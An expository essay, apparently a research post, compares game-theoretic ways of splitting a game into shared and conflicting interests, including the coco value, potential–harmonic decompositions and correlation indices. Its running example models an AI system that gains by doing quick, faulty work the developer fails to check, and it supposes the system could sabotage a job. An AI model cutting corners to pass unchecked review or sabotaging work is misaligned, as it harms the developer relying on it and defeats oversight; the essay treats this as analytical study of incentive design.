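Kalai and Kalai extend the coco value to players with private information. They assume the players share their information in C and keep it to themselves in Z. In one example, the airport has 40 customers and the beach has 200 or none, with equal probability, depending on the weather. Vendor 1 makes $1 per customer and vendor 2 makes $2.

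| Who knows the weather | Coco value |
|---|---|
| Neither vendor | 95, 145 |
| Vendor 1 only | 115, 145 |
| Vendor 2 only | 85, 175 |
| Both | 100, 160 |

A perfect forecast adds $20 to the total whichever vendor has it. But if vendor 2 has it, vendor 2's value rises by $30 and vendor 1's falls by $10, because the forecast also improves vendor 2's threats. For games like this, Kalai and Kalai add a sixth axiom, that learning more never lowers a player's own value.

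Equal sharing also gives the players a reason to tell the truth, since a lie that leads to a worse decision reduces both players' shares. If the players sign before they receive their information, the contract requires only that everyone see the actual payoffs afterwards. If they sign after receiving it, Kalai and Kalai's general method has each player seal an action in an envelope to serve as a threat. The side payment depends on what the two sealed actions would have earned, so everyone also has to find out the payoffs of actions that nobody took.

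These conditions are demanding. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a buyer and a seller with private valuations trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Kalai and Kalai avoid this result by assuming that costs and revenues are revealed later. They acknowledge that this assumption excludes principal–agent problems in which nobody can establish the payoffs afterwards.

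The developer's problem may well be of this kind. A contract giving the system half the total minus 0.2 would give it 2.8 for careful work and only 0.8 for quick work that the developer accepts. That would keep the system careful, but only if the faults are discovered, the developer can trace them to the job, and both sides can verify what the system spent on the work. Otherwise the developer can only offer a flat 0.8, and the system still gains 2 by working quickly. The coco value gives a way to divide the gains from cooperation, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden action that makes cooperation difficult.

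### Should threats count?

An action that nobody would take can still change the coco value. Suppose the AI system could also sabotage the job, which would give the developer −10 and the system 0 whether or not the developer checks. The system always gets 2 from careful work, so sabotage would never be its best choice, and the equilibrium stays the same. But the coco value changes from (3.2, 2.8) to (−2, 8). The developer would now pay the system 6 and end up worse off than with no agreement.

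Diffractor objects to this in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post in the sequence. If I can do something I don't care about and you would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value awards me $500 for not doing it. People who expect to settle disputes this way have a reason to invent worse and worse things to do to each other.

The coco value takes account of how much a threat would hurt the player who makes it. Kalai and Kalai consider a player who can either give both sides 2 or cut the other side's payoff to 0. If the cut doesn't affect the first player's own payoff, the coco value is (3, 1). If it lowers that payoff by 2 or more, the threat has no effect and the value is (2, 2). A rival formula in *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) has the same form but uses each player's separate minimax value instead of the value of the zero-sum part, Z. It gives (3, 1) however much the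 threat would hurt the player making it.

This deals with threats that hurt both sides, but not with threats that do little harm to the side making them. The dispute over those is about monotonicity in actions, the axiom that losing an action can't raise a player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend it with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If only one waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both or neither do, they get nothing. The coco value is (3, 3). Now suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. If the value became 5 for that neighbour and 1 for the other, each would want to be the first to break their own sprinkler. The axiom prevents this, and the value stays at (3, 3).

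Diffractor uses Chicken to argue the opposite. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will swerve, and the driver does well. If we add a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver sometimes swerve. Diffractor sees nothing wrong with the driver being worse off for having more options.

I doubt one rule could suit both cases. Kalai and Kalai accept that if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other just enjoys looking at it, the owner has a weak claim to payment, and (1, 5) may be more reasonable than the coco value.

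Diffractor's alternative changes what happens if talks fail. The coco value assumes that each side will carry out its threat, but in the developer's game neither would want to. If the developer accepts only one job in five, the system gets 2 by being careful every time, instead of 1.44 by carrying out its threat. If the system is careful in four jobs out of five, the developer gets 2.8 by accepting everything, instead of 1.84. In Diffractor's fallback, each side does the best it can given what the other does. The gains from agreement are still shared equally. The fallback could be a Nash equilibrium or, preferably, a correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a shared random signal and neither gains by ignoring it. Computers can find correlated equilibria in polynomial time.

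The developer's game has only one equilibrium of either kind, so we can compare the results directly:

| Fallback | Payoffs if talks fail | Payoffs after agreement | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats from Z (coco value) | 1.84, 1.44 | 3.2, 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Equilibrium | 1, 2 | 2.5, 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Separate minimax values | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 2 |

The equilibrium fallback is worse for the developer than the coco value here, because the coco value rewards the developer's threats as well as the system's. But the equilibrium fallback protects the developer from sabotage, since giving the system the option to sabotage leaves the result at (2.5, 3.5).

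Many games have more than one equilibrium, and Diffractor has no settled way to choose between them or to extend the idea to larger groups. A later proposal, the ROSE value, avoids the first problem by using a hypothetical coin toss to decide who commits to a strategy first. The first player can pay the second to cooperate, but has to offer at least what the second could get by responding selfishly. The second player keeps any further gains. In the developer's game, the developer gets 10/3 by going first and 3 by going second, so the ROSE value is about (3.17, 2.83). This is close to the coco value, but the option of sabotage doesn't change the ROSE value. Diffractor warns that the rule resists only some kinds of threat.

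Some readers defended the coco value. One reader, commenting on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, points out that a player can choose a whole policy in advance, including what to do if talks fail. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so making it can be part of the best policy even if carrying it out would leave the player worse off. The reader adds that an equilibrium fallback has its own perverse incentive, since players could gain by changing their preferences before they bargain. The reader suggests using whatever actually happens when talks break down as the fallback, but this is hard to observe if the players always reach agreement.

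## The case for splitting incentives instead of payoffs

Players who can sign a contract care about their full payoffs, because the contract can fix both players' actions. Without one, each player controls only their own action, so their choice depends only on what they gain by changing it. Suppose careful work brought the developer an extra 10, whether or not the developer checked it. This wouldn't affect what the developer gains or loses by accepting work instead of checking it, so the equilibrium would stay the same. But the sum-and-difference split would change, because half of the extra 10 would go into C and half into Z.

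Candogan and colleagues therefore split incentives instead of payoffs. They first set aside the part of each player's payoff that the player can't influence. They then divide the rest into a potential part, in which every series of improvements ends, and a harmonic part, in which improvements cycle.

### A map of possible moves

To see a game's incentives, we can draw a point for each outcome and join two points if a single player can get from one to the other by changing their action. We label each line with what that player gains by moving. The developer's game gives a square. At each corner, one player gains by switching, and these moves lead around the square and back to the start, with gains that add up to 10.

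In a potential game this can't happen. We can give every outcome a single number, its potential, so that whenever one player changes action, that player's gain equals the rise in the potential. A loop of such changes ends at the outcome where it began, so the potential returns to its starting value and the gains add up to zero. The players' payoffs may differ, but their incentives are the same as in a common-interest game in which every player's payoff is the potential.

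In a harmonic game, if we add up the gains from every move that any player could make from a given outcome, counting losses as negative, the total is always zero. In every cell of matching pennies, for example, one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2.

Candogan and colleagues get their split from the Helmholtz decomposition, a theorem that separates a flow on a network into a part that runs downhill and parts that circulate. In general, a flow can circulate around triangles, but a triangle on the map of a game always joins three actions of the same player. That player's gains around the triangle cancel, so only longer loops can have circulation.

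The developer's game has only one loop, so its harmonic part is the average gain around that loop, 10/4 = 2.5 on each side. The potential part is the rest.

| Move | Gain | Harmonic part | Potential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| System switches to quick work when the developer accepts | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Developer starts checking quick work | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| System switches to careful work when the developer checks | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
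| Developer stops checking careful work | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

### Computing the three parts

Larger games have many loops, but the calculation is still short if there are two players with equally many actions:

1. For each action of the other player, average a player's payoffs over their own actions. These averages are the nonstrategic part. Subtract them from the payoffs.
2. Take what remains of the row player's payoffs, subtract what remains of the column player's, and halve the result.
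3. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column. This gives the row player's payoffs in the harmonic part. The column player's are the same with the opposite sign.
4. Subtract the harmonic part from what remained after step 1. This leaves the potential part.

The developer gets 4 or 2 when the system is careful, an average of 3, and averages −1 when the system is quick. The system averages 3 when the developer accepts and 0 when the developer checks. Subtracting these averages leaves the developer with 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. It leaves the system with −1 and 1 in the top row and 2 and −2 in the bottom row. The half-differences are 1 and −1 in the top row and −1.5 and 1.5 in the bottom row. Each row averages zero, but the columns average −0.25 and 0.25, so step 3 turns every entry into 1.25 or −1.25.

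| Part | Accept/Careful | Accept/Quick | Check/Careful | Check/Quick | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstrategic | 3, 3 | −1, 3 | 3, 0 | −1, 0 | 38 |
| Potential | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | −0.25, −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Harmonic | 1.25, −1.25 | −1.25, 1.25 | −1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, −1.25 | 12.5 |
| Full game | 4, 2 | −2, 4 | 2, 2 | 0, −2 | 52 |

The harmonic part is matching pennies with a stake of 1.25. The developer wins by accepting careful work or checking quick work, and the system wins when the developer accepts quick work or checks careful work.

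The sums of squares of the three parts add up to the original 52 because the parts are at right angles to one another, as C and Z are. Removing the nonstrategic part leaves 14, and the harmonic part accounts for 12.5 of that, or about 89%, so by this measure the game is mostly conflict. In the sum-and-difference split, the same game is mostly common interest, because Z accounts for 22 of the 52, or about 42%.

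### What the parts predict

Every potential game has at least one equilibrium in pure strategies. At the outcome with the highest potential, nobody can gain by changing their own action, since any such gain would raise the potential further. Players can also reach an equilibrium without planning, by taking turns making changes that benefit them. Each change raises the potential, so with finitely many outcomes the changes must eventually stop.

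Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium. At a pure equilibrium, no player can gain by switching actions, and in a harmonic game the gains from all possible switches add up to zero. Each gain must therefore be zero, so every player is indifferent between all their actions. Candogan and colleagues show that this happens only in exceptional cases. They also show that every harmonic game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses all their actions with equal probability. In two-player harmonic games where both players have the same number of actions, this is generally the only equilibrium.

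The predictions are less sharp for a game that mixes the two. In the potential part of the developer's game, the system does better by being careful whatever the developer does, and the developer does better by checking careful work. The only equilibrium is therefore Check/Careful, whereas in C it was Accept/Careful. So the potential part isn't simply a corrected version of the players' shared interest, and its best outcome needn't be the best one for them overall.

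Candogan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the closest potential game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. Their limit on what any player could gain by switching shrinks with the harmonic part, so it is useful for games that are nearly potential games. It doesn't help with the developer's game, where the limit is about 7.1 but no switch gains more than 4.

### Conflict between players who don't affect each other

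The main argument for splitting incentives is that the sum-and-difference split can find conflict where neither player has any influence on the other. Candogan and colleagues give this example:

| Row player, column player | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **y** | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |

The row player gets 1 from x and −1 from y, and the column player gets 1 from a and −1 from b, whatever the other player does. Yet the players get different payoffs in two of the cells, so the zero-sum part Z isn't zero there. Measured by sums of squares, the game is half conflict and half common interest. The potential–harmonic split instead puts the whole game in the potential part.

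In the Z part of this example, the row player gets 0 or 1 from x and −1 or 0 from y, and the column player gets the opposite amounts. The game is zero-sum, but x and a are still dominant, so neither player has any reason to outguess the other. It is also a potential game. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) argues that zero-sum games are the wrong opposite of potential games because some games are both. If a game can be both, we can't predict how players will behave from its position between the two. No game is both potential and harmonic, except games in which no player has an incentive to choose one action over another.

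Candogan and colleagues describe their split as "more natural". It separates what affects the players' choices from what doesn't, and each part has its own kind of equilibrium. It also gives the same potential and harmonic parts for any two strategically equivalent games, meaning games that differ only in their nonstrategic parts.

The two splits are still closely related. The following table gives the dimension of each class of games for two players with h actions each. The dimension is the number of payoffs we can choose freely before the rest are determined. The potential and harmonic games in the table may have any nonstrategic part.

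| | Zero-sum | Common-interest | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Potential** | 2h − 1 | h² | h² + 2h − 1 |
| **Harmonic** | h² − 2h + 2 | 1 | h² + 1 |
| **All games** | h² | h² | 2h² |

Every common-interest game is a potential game, and the only common-interest games that are also harmonic have the same payoff in every cell. When each player has ten actions, the space of zero-sum games has 100 dimensions and shares 82 of them with the harmonic games. With two actions each, it has four dimensions and shares two. Even when the overlap is large, a zero-sum game with randomly chosen payoffs will almost certainly be neither potential nor harmonic, and the Z part of the developer's game is neither.

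### The harm that incentives leave out

The prisoner's dilemma is the most serious problem for this view. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. We can assign a potential of 0 to mutual cooperation, 2 to each outcome with one defector, and 3 to mutual defection. A player's gain from defecting then always equals the rise in potential, so the prisoner's dilemma is a potential game and its harmonic part is zero. Any measure of conflict based on the harmonic part would show no conflict in this game.

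The following game has exactly the same incentives:

| Row player, column player | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −3, −3 | −1, −1 |
| **Defect** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both players still defect, but now they have identical payoffs, and mutual defection is the best outcome for both. The two games differ only in how each player's action affects the other's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's cooperation raises a player's payoff by 3.5 on average, while here it lowers it by 1.5. So the harm in the prisoner's dilemma comes entirely from the nonstrategic part.

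Candogan and colleagues prove that, for any game with a pure equilibrium, we can change the nonstrategic part alone so that the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes, those that no other outcome dominates. Two games can therefore have the same potential and harmonic parts even though equilibrium play is efficient in one but not the other.

The developer's game has no pure equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but we can do something similar:

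| Developer, AI system | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 2/3, −1 | −2/3, 1 |
| **Check** | −4/3, 2 | 4/3, −2 |

Every gain from switching is the same as in the original game, so the developer still accepts two-thirds of jobs and the system is still careful half the time. But in every cell the system's payoff is now −1.5 times the developer's, so no outcome is better for both than any other, and they would have nothing to negotiate about. In the original game, moving from the equilibrium to Accept/Careful would raise the developer's payoff by 3 without lowering the system's. We can't tell which of the two games we are in by looking at incentives.

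In the original game's equilibrium, the developer gets 1 and the system gets 2, and these payoffs also come entirely from the nonstrategic part. A player who mixes over all their actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so their payoff equals the average over their own actions, which is how we defined the nonstrategic part. This average is half of 3 plus half of −1 for the developer and two-thirds of 3 for the system.

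Nearly all of the common interest in C comes from the nonstrategic part too. If we remove that part before computing C, the entries of C fall from 3, 1, 2 and −1 to 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.5, and the share of Z in the sum of squares rises from 42% to 93%. This sensitivity is a flaw when we want to predict what the players will do on their own, but we need it to work out how much they could gain from an agreement, or what each could demand. If careful work brings the developer the extra 10, the incentives don't change, but the coco value goes from (3.2, 2.8) to (9, 7). The system can demand more because carrying out a threat to work quickly would now do more damage.

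A player with no choice of action gets only nonstrategic payoffs. In the earlier example, the developer hands the checking to a second AI system and loses 2 if both systems are careless, while each system gains 1. The two systems have identical payoffs, so they are playing a potential game. The developer makes no choice, so the loss of 2 is nonstrategic and the harmonic part is zero. The sum-and-difference split at least puts that loss in the remainder.

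### Games with the incentives of a zero-sum game

Hwang and Rey-Bellet combine the two approaches. A potential game is strategically equivalent to a common-interest game, so they define a matching class of games that are strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

In a contest, for example, two firms spend money to compete for a prize, and each firm's chance of winning depends on how much both spend. Their payoffs add up to the value of the prize minus everything they spend, so the game is not zero-sum, and both firms could gain by spending less. If we add the rival's spending to each firm's payoff, their incentives don't change, because neither firm controls what its rival spends. The payoffs now always add up to the value of the prize, so subtracting half that value from each gives a zero-sum game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use this to show that a standard version of the contest has only one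 equilibrium. They also show that a two-player game with finitely many actions and the incentives of a zero-sum game generally has just one equilibrium.

Some games have the incentives of both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. This happens whenever neither player's incentives depend on the other player, as in the example with x, y, a and b. Adding the other player's payoff to each player's own gives a common-interest game, and subtracting it gives a zero-sum game, but neither change affects what the players want to do. Hwang and Rey-Bellet therefore put such games in a separate class instead of counting them as half conflict or as purely potential.

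Their full decomposition has four parts, which we can find with a short test when each player has two actions. For each player, we add the payoffs on one diagonal of the table and subtract those on the other. This gives 4 + 0 − (−2) − 2 = 4 for the developer and 2 + (−2) − 4 − 2 = −6 for the system. The game would be a potential game if the two numbers were equal, and it would have the incentives of a zero-sum game if they were opposites, such as 4 and −4. It is neither, so we take the half-sum, −1, and the half-difference, 5, and spread each over the four cells.

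| Part | Payoffs in the developer's game | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Common interest | Both get −0.25 at Accept/Careful and Check/Quick, and 0.25 elsewhere | 0.5 |
| Zero-sum | Matching pennies with a stake of 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Each player's own action | The system gets 0.5 for careful work and −0.5 for quick work | 1 |
| Nonstrategic | As before | 38 |

In effect, this applies the sum-and-difference split only to the part of the game in which the players' choices interact. The zero-sum part is the same as the harmonic part above, and the potential part is now split in two. Hwang and Rey-Bellet note that their zero-sum part and the harmonic part are always the same when the players have the same number of actions, but can differ otherwise.

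The common-interest part is small, and it favours accepting quick work and checking careful work, which neither player would call a shared goal. It appears only because the developer's decision changes the system's incentives by 6, while the system's decision changes the developer's by 4, so the two effects don't quite cancel.

Each part has its own kind of equilibrium. In two-player games, the part that depends on each player's own action generally gives both players a dominant action. If the players have the same number of actions, the zero-sum part generally has a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses every action with equal probability. The common-interest part can have several equilibria. Hwang and Rey-Bellet illustrate this with a two-player, three-action game. They start with a game that rewards both players for matching, then add rock-paper-scissors and a bonus for choosing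 the first action. With modest amounts of both, the game has seven symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy; three are pure and four are mixed. If the rock-paper-scissors payoffs are large enough, only one mixed equilibrium remains, and if the bonus is large enough, both players take the first action.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet give the prisoner's dilemma as an example of a game with the same incentives as a zero-sum game and also as a common-interest game. This is exactly right if defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the other player does. In the version used here, it gains 2 or 1 depending on the other player's choice, so there is also a small common-interest part. In either case, you can't tell from its incentives alone whether the prisoner's dilemma is about conflict or common interest.

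### How learners behave under conflict

Since 2024, several papers have shown that the harmonic part is a good guide to how learning algorithms behave when interests conflict. Most of them use a broader definition of a harmonic game. Legacci and colleagues give each action a positive weight and call a game harmonic if, at every outcome, the players' gains from switching actions sum to zero when each gain is multiplied by the weight of the action the player switches to.

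The developer's game meets this definition exactly if Accept has a weight of 2 and the other three actions have a weight of 1. At Check/Quick, for example, the developer would lose 2 by accepting, which the weight doubles to 4, and the system would gain 4 by being careful. The weights also give the equilibrium, in which the developer accepts twice as often as it checks and the system is careful as often as it is quick. Such weights exist for any game with two players and two actions each in which the players' profitable switches form a cycle through the four outcomes. By this definition the developer's game is 100% conflict, up from 89%, although both sides could still gain from an agreement.

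Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, study players who adjust smoothly in continuous time using exponential weights, a method that shifts probability towards actions that have done well so far. In harmonic games, the players almost always come back arbitrarily close to where they started, again and again, without settling down. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) contrasts this with potential games, where learning keeps increasing the potential. In a harmonic game, a certain quantity stays constant, so the players can't spiral in towards an equilibrium.

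*No-regret learning in harmonic games* shows the same pattern for a wider family of methods called follow-the-regularized-leader. At each moment, a player chooses the mixed strategy that would have earned the most so far, after subtracting a penalty that keeps the player from committing too quickly. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned than the player did. In continuous time, regret stays below a fixed limit. This is enough to determine the long-run average payoffs in the developer's game, because its incentives are those of a zero-sum game up to a change of units. The averages approach 1 and 2, even if the two sides' strategies cycle forever.

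Real algorithms do worse because they learn in separate steps. Standard follow-the-regularized-leader can drift away from the equilibrium and end in a perpetual cycle in which each player responds to the other's last move. Legacci and colleagues prove that with a small change, using recent feedback to anticipate the next round, the players converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point.

*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) works out how fast this happens. With small enough steps, and under a mild condition that all two-player harmonic games meet, a measure of the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially. Without the anticipation, players in such games move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate. For the developer and the system, anticipation would replace endless cycling with a steady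 two-thirds acceptance rate and careful work half the time, but it wouldn't bring them any closer to Accept/Careful.

These results cover games with no potential part. In a mixed game, a large harmonic part doesn't always cause cycling. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) studies agents who choose priority levels and do better the earlier they are served. These games have a harmonic part, but it changes only the size of the gains. An agent gains only by raising its own priority, so improvements must eventually end.

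The same would happen in the developer's game if the reward for quick work that passes unchecked fell from 4 to 1. The harmonic part would still make up 49% of the incentives by sum of squares. But the system would lose 1 by switching to quick work when the developer accepts, which would break the loop and make Accept/Careful an equilibrium.

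## How units, baselines and lists of actions change the split

Measured by sums of squares, the developer's game is 58% common interest in the sum-and-difference split, while its incentives are 89% conflict in the potential–harmonic split. The two splits measure different things, and both percentages also depend on how we write the game down. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs can change the first percentage, and changing one player's units or listing the same action twice can change either. None of these changes affects what the players prefer or do.

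### A formula for the common-interest share

Let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared entries of A, and let ⟨A, B⟩ be what we get by multiplying each entry of A by the matching entry of B and adding up the products. Both players get (A + B)/2 in the common-interest part, so its squared payoffs add up to

2‖(A + B)/2‖² = (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 + ⟨A, B⟩.

Dividing by the total for the whole game, ‖A‖² + ‖B‖², gives

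common-interest share = 1/2 + ⟨A, B⟩/(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

In the developer's game, ‖A‖² is 24, ‖B‖² is 28 and ⟨A, B⟩ is 8 − 8 + 4 + 0 = 4, so the common-interest share is 1/2 + 4/52, or 58%. It would be 100% only if A = B, and 0% only if B = −A.

The products depend on which payoffs are positive, and so on where each player's zero is. We can remove this dependence by subtracting each player's average payoff from all of that player's payoffs, which is called centring. If we then rescale the payoffs so that ‖A‖ = ‖B‖, the fraction in the formula becomes half the correlation coefficient ρ, and

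common-interest share = (1 + ρ)/2.

The correlation is 1 if the two players' payoffs rise and fall in exact proportion across the outcomes, −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In the developer's game it is about −0.10, so the share is 45%.

These two derivations and the figures below without a named source are original calculations, but the ideas behind them have precedents. In *Game Harmony*, Zizzo (2000) proposed measuring how far players' interests agree by the correlation of their payoffs. Zizzo counts every outcome, not just the equilibrium, because both players get the same payoff in the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and a measure based on that outcome alone would show no conflict.

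In *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022) use the zero-sum part's share after centring as their index, without equalising the sizes of the two players' payoffs. The index is 0.55 for the developer's game. They test it against experiments, including one in which two people divide their resources between producing something together and fighting over who gets it. The index is 0.24 when fighting harder has a modest effect on how the product is divided, and 0.43 when the effect is large. Participants put more resources into fighting when the effect was large.

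The index can also change a lot when equilibrium behaviour doesn't. Suppose four people each decide how much of a dollar to put into a fund, and each of them receives 40 cents for every dollar in it. Demuynck and colleagues' formula gives an index of 0.89, which falls to 0.38 if each person receives 80 cents instead. Contributing still costs each person more than they get back, so selfish players contribute nothing in either case, but they miss out on much more in the second.

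All these measures have the weakness of treating a game as a list of outcomes and ignoring which actions lead to each one. The prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock contain the same four pairs of payoffs in different cells, so they have the same correlation, −0.69, and the same common-interest share after centring, 15%. But players who follow their own interests do well only in Deadlock.

### Baselines

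Centring lowers the common-interest share of the developer's game from 58% to 45%, so the game changes from mostly common interest to mostly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share falls from 64% to 15%. Larger constants have larger effects. Adding 10 to every payoff in the developer's game raises the share to 98%, while adding 10 to the developer's payoffs and subtracting 10 from the system's lowers it to 4%.

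The formula treats a constant as part of the game. If both players get 10 more whatever happens, the extra 10 goes into C and outweighs everything else. If one gets 10 more and the other 10 less, the change goes into Z. Centring removes these constants, and Demuynck and colleagues prove that centring the game before or after splitting it gives the same result.

The coco value handles constants differently. By shift invariance, adding 10 to a player's payoffs adds 10 to that player's value. Demuynck and colleagues illustrate the contrast with three games that all have a coco value of (95, 145). The hot-dog game in which neither vendor knows the weather has an index of 0.51. In another game, player 2 always gets exactly 50 more than player 1, so they agree about everything and the index is 0. In the third, almost every gain for one player is a loss for the other, and the index is 0.997. Players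 who can sign contracts and pay each other would get the same result in all three games, but without contracts they would find cooperation much harder in the third.

Centring isn't always the right choice, because zero can mark a meaningful baseline. In ordinary speech, people call a deal "positive-sum" if it leaves the parties better off than they would be without it. *"Zero Sum" Is a Misnomer*, a post about game-theory terminology, distinguishes this everyday sense from the technical one, in which a game includes no comparison with a world without the interaction unless we add one.

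If zero is what the developer and the system would each get without the job, the 58% figure compares each outcome with not doing the job. The 45% figure compares the job's outcomes with one another, which is more useful if the job is going ahead anyway. Removing the whole nonstrategic part, which left a common-interest share of only 7%, goes further by giving each player a separate baseline for each of the other player's actions.

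### Units

If we double all the system's payoffs, the equilibrium stays the same, but the developer's coco value rises from 3.2 to 3.375 and the system's falls from 2.8 to 2.31 in its original units.

The developer now transfers 0.625 to the system instead of 0.8. Each unit transferred is also worth only half an original unit to the system, so the system gains about 0.31. For other multipliers, the table gives the share without centring and the coco value in the original units.

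| System's payoffs multiplied by | Common-interest share | Best outcome in C | Coco value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 56% | Accept/Careful | 3, 4 |
| 1 | 58% | Accept/Careful | 3.2, 2.8 |
| 2 | 56% | Accept/Careful | 3.375, 2.31 |
| 4 | 53% | Accept/Quick | 4.5, 2.38 |

If the multiplier is k, the entries of C are 2 + k for Accept/Careful and 2k − 1 for Accept/Quick. When k is above 3, the second is larger, so the outcome with the highest "common" payoff gives the system its highest payoff and the developer their lowest. Under the coco value with k = 4, the developer accepts faulty work, for a payoff of −2, and receives 6.5 from the system as compensation. This makes sense if the system can actually give the developer something worth 6.5, but not if someone has just written its rewards in smaller units.

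The share changes less, for two reasons. Multiplying B by a positive number never changes the sign of ⟨A, B⟩, so it can't move the share from one side of 50% to the other. The share of the developer's game also starts close to 50%, and making one player's payoffs much larger than the other's moves it closer still.

This pull towards 50% can hide even perfect conflict or perfect agreement. *"Zero Sum" Is a Misnomer* describes matching pennies with a prize of 100 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Their preferences are still exactly opposed, but the payoffs no longer add up to a constant, and the common-interest share is 49% even after centring. Zizzo gives a game where one player's payoffs are 4, 1, 1 and 2 and the other's are half as large in every cell. Their preferences are identical, yet the common-interest share is only 90%, with or without centring.

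The post on terminology therefore recommends a test that matches Schelling's for the two pure cases. Changing the units changes how steep the line through the outcomes is, but not whether it slopes up or down. The correlation correctly identifies the pure cases, with values of 1 and −1. Using it for the cases in between still requires a rule for putting the two players' payoffs on one scale, and dividing each player's payoffs by their spread is only one such rule.

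Splitting incentives also gives results that depend on the units. If we double the system's payoffs, the harmonic part falls from 89% of the incentives to 73%. *Decomposition of games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect in matching pennies. If the row player's payoffs are 2 and −2 while the column player's remain 1 and −1, the harmonic part is matching pennies with a stake of 1.5. The rest is a game in which both players get 0.5 when the coins match and lose 0.5 when they don't. A tenth of the game now looks like coordination, even though the players have no common interest.

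### Listing an action twice

Suppose the system can work quickly by skipping the tests or by skimming the instructions, and each player's payoff is the same either way. We could list these as one action, Quick, or as two. If we list two, C and Z each get a repeated column, but the coco value is still (3.2, 2.8), as the redundancy axiom requires.

Listing Quick twice lowers the common-interest share from 58% to 45%, because the column in which interests conflict more now counts twice. Listing Careful twice instead raises the share to 70%. With enough repetitions, we can bring the share as close as we like to 17% (by repeating Quick) or 93% (by repeating Careful). Centring doesn't prevent this, because listing Quick twice also lowers the centred share, from 45% to 40%. (The two 45% figures match by coincidence.)

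The potential–harmonic split has the same problem. With Quick listed twice, the harmonic part falls from 89% of the incentives to 77%. Abdou and colleagues again use matching pennies, where giving the row player two identical ways to show tails adds a potential part and a nonstrategic part that the original game lacked. By Candogan and colleagues' measure, the potential part then makes up about 9% of the incentives.

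Abdou and colleagues solve this by attaching weights to the split. Each action has a weight, and if an action is duplicated, the two copies share its weight. Each player also has a second set of weights, on the other players' actions, which offsets changes in that player's units. If we double the system's payoffs, for instance, we halve the system's second set of weights. They prove that, with these adjustments, changing the game and then splitting it gives the same result as splitting it and then changing the parts. In the developer's game, the harmonic share stays at 89% in both cases. With equal weights on the other players' actions, the method also covers an action that is equivalent to a mixture of others, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to be careful.

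But the weights keep the split consistent only once we have decided which units were the original ones and which actions are really the same. Abdou and colleagues show that two sets of weights give the same split for every game only if one is proportional to the other, but the mathematics doesn't determine which set is right.

The second decision is awkward in practice because an AI system that writes programs can be careless in thousands of ways, and the payoffs will rarely be exactly equal. If the developer's payoff is −2 when the system skips the tests and −2.01 when it skims the instructions, the two actions aren't duplicates, but it would be odd to give them twice the weight of one action.

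### Weighting outcomes by how likely they are

We could avoid arguing about how to list the actions by weighting each outcome by its probability. If the system divides its quick work equally between two identical methods, each gets half the probability and the total is unchanged. Demuynck and colleagues allow such weights in the general version of their index, but their applications weight all outcomes equally.

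With equal weights, the threat that most damages the developer's bargaining position makes the game look more cooperative. The option of sabotage lowered the developer's coco value to −2, but it raises the correlation-based share from 45% to 66%, because sabotage gives both players less than their average payoff.

If we weight outcomes by how often they occur in equilibrium, sabotage has a weight of zero. In the original game, Accept/Careful and Accept/Quick each have a weight of one-third, and the two outcomes with checking have one-sixth each. The correlation-based share is then 37% rather than 45%, mainly because Check/Quick, which is bad for both sides, counts for less.

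Weighting outcomes by their probability assumes that we can predict what the players will do, and it mixes their interests with their conduct. If the developer commits to checking often enough that the system is always careful, the system's payoff is 2 in every outcome that occurs. Because its payoff doesn't vary, the correlation is undefined, even though the system still prefers quick work that passes unchecked. Weighting by probability also ignores threats that bargainers may rely on but never carry out, so it wouldn't be suitable for working out what each player can claim.

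### Choosing a common unit

Money is the simplest common unit, and Kalai and Kalai use it. Friedman, in *Utility*, describes an old defence of using money. A given sum may bring one person more utility than another, but such differences usually average out when a change affects many people. This defence fails in a two-player game because there are too few people for the differences to average out.

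The system's payoffs are especially hard to express in money. The developer could value the effort that careful work takes at the market price of computing power, but the approval that quick work might win has no market price.

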